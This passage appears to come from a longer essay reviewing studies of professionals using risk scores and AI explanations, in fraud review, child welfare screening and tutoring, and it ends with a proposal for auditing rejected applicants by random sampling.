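Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline real payments to an online retailer. At first the analysts saw only the payment details, such as the shipping address. Later they also saw the retailer's fraud score, and later still an explanation listing the six features that had moved the score most. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

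With the payment details alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took about 60 seconds per payment. Adding the score cut the time to 45 seconds but reduced accuracy to 51%. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but none of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The fall from 62% to 51% was significant only under the researchers' looser-than-usual threshold (p = 0.08).

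The researchers had chosen the payments so that half were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the real fraud rate of 15%. They let the analysts pass suspicious payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and measured how much revenue wrong decisions would cost the retailer. They also added fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

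| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| Score explained by SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
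| Score with random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

This time the score improved the analysts' accuracy instead of reducing it. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, but they slowed the analysts down. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table, while missing every fraud.

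Most of the time saved with the score seems to have come from analysts asking for help less often. The researchers counted ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9% of payments when they had only the details, and 2.2% when they also had the score. If the averages include those ten minutes, as the paper implies, this difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

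The analysts' fraud detection rate was about ten percentage points lower with real explanations than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that explanations are harmless.

The explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real explanations. They also rated the information much lower when the explanations were fake, so they could tell good reasons from bad ones, but this didn't improve their decisions.

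In both experiments the analysts saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice or boredom could account for some of the changes. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by the end the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations. The repeat experiment collected 3,500 decisions, but all from three people, so it can describe how those three work but might not predict how other analysts would behave.

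### Hotline workers and wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county will investigate. Since 2016, software has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records about the family. If the software predicts a very high risk that the child will end up in care, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

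For a time, a software fault produced some wrong scores. To check whether the workers noticed, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have given. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the top range.

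The workers could do this because they heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. Many had also learned the job before the software arrived.

The software didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the fault by showing workers that the inputs were wrong. They think it might also have hidden the fault, by persuading workers that they no longer needed to open the original records.

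However, this study measured correctness against the score the model produces from the right data. The workers evidently recovered information that the fault had lost, but this doesn't show that they, or the model, were right about which children were in danger.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same county. Most knew very little about how the score worked, even after years of using it. The county had told them little so that they wouldn't tailor the information they entered to get the score they wanted. The workers made a game of guessing scores before the software displayed them, and worked out some patterns in its scoring that way.

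The workers overrode the score mainly because of things it couldn't take into account. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other, which raised the score without showing that the child was at risk. An explanation showing that repeated reports are the main reason for a high score could help a worker who knows about the feud, because she would know to discount them. One screener wanted to see what the score would have been without a certain factor, which is a counterfactual.

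Professionals who override an algorithm do not always correct it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) credits Allegheny's workers with reducing racial disparities that the software would have caused. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

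### What screeners said would help

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with social workers in a Colorado county to design explanations for a similar score. Thirteen screeners and twelve data or social scientists then tried them on up to seven cases each. The cases combined real reports, with the names changed, and simulated data about the families.

Both groups strongly preferred a list, calculated with SHAP, showing how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. Screeners called it helpful in 92% of the cases they analysed, compared with 16% for a tool that let them change factors and see the new score. Nobody chose a list of the factors that had the most influence on the model's scores overall.

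The list of contributions also opened by default, which may have boosted its rating. More importantly, the researchers didn't test whether any of the displays led to better decisions. The fraud analysts also rated real explanations well, but their decisions didn't improve.

The screeners' objections may be more informative than their preferences. They rejected a display of similar past cases because their training discourages them from deciding one family's case by looking at another's. They also wanted fewer factors, since the model used more than 400 and most made almost no difference. These comments show which explanations would suit their work, but not which would improve it.

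The scientists said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. One scientist wrote that they had no idea what was going on in the case and had deferred to the model.

### A field trial without explanations

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to children when social workers could see a risk score. Their trial included 4,681 children and took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five people meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see scores only for randomly chosen households. The workers knew what information the model used and what it predicted, but got no explanation of individual scores.

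The teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did better on a combined measure of hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment, although that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams' written notes suggest that they got this result because the score, which mostly summarised a family's past contact with the agency, left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family and what the caller was reporting now. The result did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores.

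So a score can help professionals without an explanation. The trial can't show whether explanations would have helped more, because no group received them. It also differs from the officer's situation because the teams discussed every report, whatever its score. Allegheny's workers also dealt with every call. In both places, a wrong score could mislead people, but they still saw the case. An officer who stops reading after the fourth name will miss anyone wrongly ranked below it.

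### Are experts harder to mislead?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave the same task to 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". They saw a verdict from GPT-4, a language model, which the researchers arranged to be right in 16 of every 20 cases. Depending on the condition, they also saw GPT-4's written reasoning, the praise with relevant words highlighted, or both.

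| What people saw | Tutors wrong when AI was wrong | Online participants wrong when AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when AI was right | Online participants wrong when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
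| Verdict and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

The paper treats the first two columns as overreliance and the last two as underreliance. This exaggerates the AI's influence, because about half of the participants' judgments on the cases that GPT-4 got wrong were mistaken even without its advice (top row). Compared with no advice, a wrong verdict alone raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants.

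Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Perhaps this is because written reasoning gives people reasons to accept the verdict, whereas highlighting only marks some words and leaves people to judge them. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and both took time. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case with only the verdict, but 10 or more with an explanation.

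As in the car experiment, the gain depended on how often the AI was right. Compared with the verdict alone, written reasoning raised tutors' error rate by 9 percentage points when GPT-4 was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when GPT-4 was right. If GPT-4 had been right less than about 64% of the time and tutors had behaved the same way, the reasoning would have made them less accurate overall. These figures are rough because each tutor saw only four wrong verdicts in each condition.

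Tutors followed less of the wrong advice than online participants did, but also less of the right advice, so they were less accurate overall (71% against 75%). The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no better at this task than the online participants, who had just completed the same short training. The study therefore compares people who were more and less sceptical of the AI, and doesn't really test whether expertise helps or hurts.

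The scepticism of Allegheny's hotline workers was more useful, since they overrode the score more often when it was wrong. They could probably do this because they had the call and the family's records, whereas the tutors read the same few sentences as GPT-4. The fraud analysts' position was closer to the tutors'. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model picked up signals in the payment data that the analysts would have noticed anyway.

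If this is right, people's job titles matter less than whether they can see information the software lacks. A recruiter working from the same CV as the software may have little basis for correcting its ranking. But a nurse doing triage can look at the patient, and a grant reviewer may know that another laboratory has already tried the proposed method. None of these studies tested those jobs, so this is a prediction. Evidence from medicine can also be hard to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted low oxygen levels better with an explained warning system than without it. The experiment didn't test warnings without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

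### Finding mistakes below the cut-off

In all these studies, professionals could correct only the cases that reached them. The retailer's software automatically approves about 82% of payments and declines about 3%, so analysts mostly see payments with scores in between. Explanations shown to analysts can't help an honest customer whose payment is declined automatically.

Mistakes can also stay hidden when somebody has read the case. In Allegheny, the share of investigated reports that led the county to open a new case for the family rose from 18% to 21% after the county began using the software. But if the county investigates 45 of every 100 reports and opens a new case in 9 of them, that share is 20% whether the other 55 reports include one child in danger or twenty. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject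 of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Their trial avoided this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. Even so, some maltreated children never go to hospital, and some injuries are accidents. The records can therefore show that one group did better on average, but not which decisions were wrong. A college has no similar records for the applicants it turns away.

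A college could instead have people review a random sample of the applicants it rejected. Suppose a larger college rejects 800 of its 1,000 applicants. It picks 100 of the 800 at random, mixes their files with some from applicants it selected, and gives them to officers without the ranks, scores or explanations. The officers compare the typed marks with the original papers and judge whether each applicant should have had an interview.

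Mixing the files stops officers from assuming that every applicant in the pile deserved to be there, and lets them compare rejected applicants with people who got in. Two officers should read each file separately, since some apparent mistakes will be differences of opinion.

If the review finds five clear mistakes in the 100 files, the best estimate is 40 among all 800, but the true number could plausibly be between about 12 and 90. If it finds none, there could still be around 20. The college would need a bigger sample to find rare mistakes. It could also take more files from just below the cut-off, where a small error is most likely to deprive someone of a place, as long as it adjusted the estimate for the extra files.

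The sample has to be random because the obvious alternatives miss people. Applicants who complain are probably more confident than those who don't, and a review of near misses would never reach someone ranked last because of a typing error. The retailer could do a similar check with little effort by having an analyst phone a few customers whose payments the software had declined. A child protection agency would find it harder to justify, because each extra investigation takes up a social worker's time and intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong. The agency could start by reading the paperwork a second time.

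Once the college knows which rejections were mistakes, it could use the same files to test whether explanations help. It would give the files, with their original ranks, to officers who haven't seen them before. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would also get the explanations. The college could then count how many wrong rejections each group finds and how many correct rejections each group overturns.
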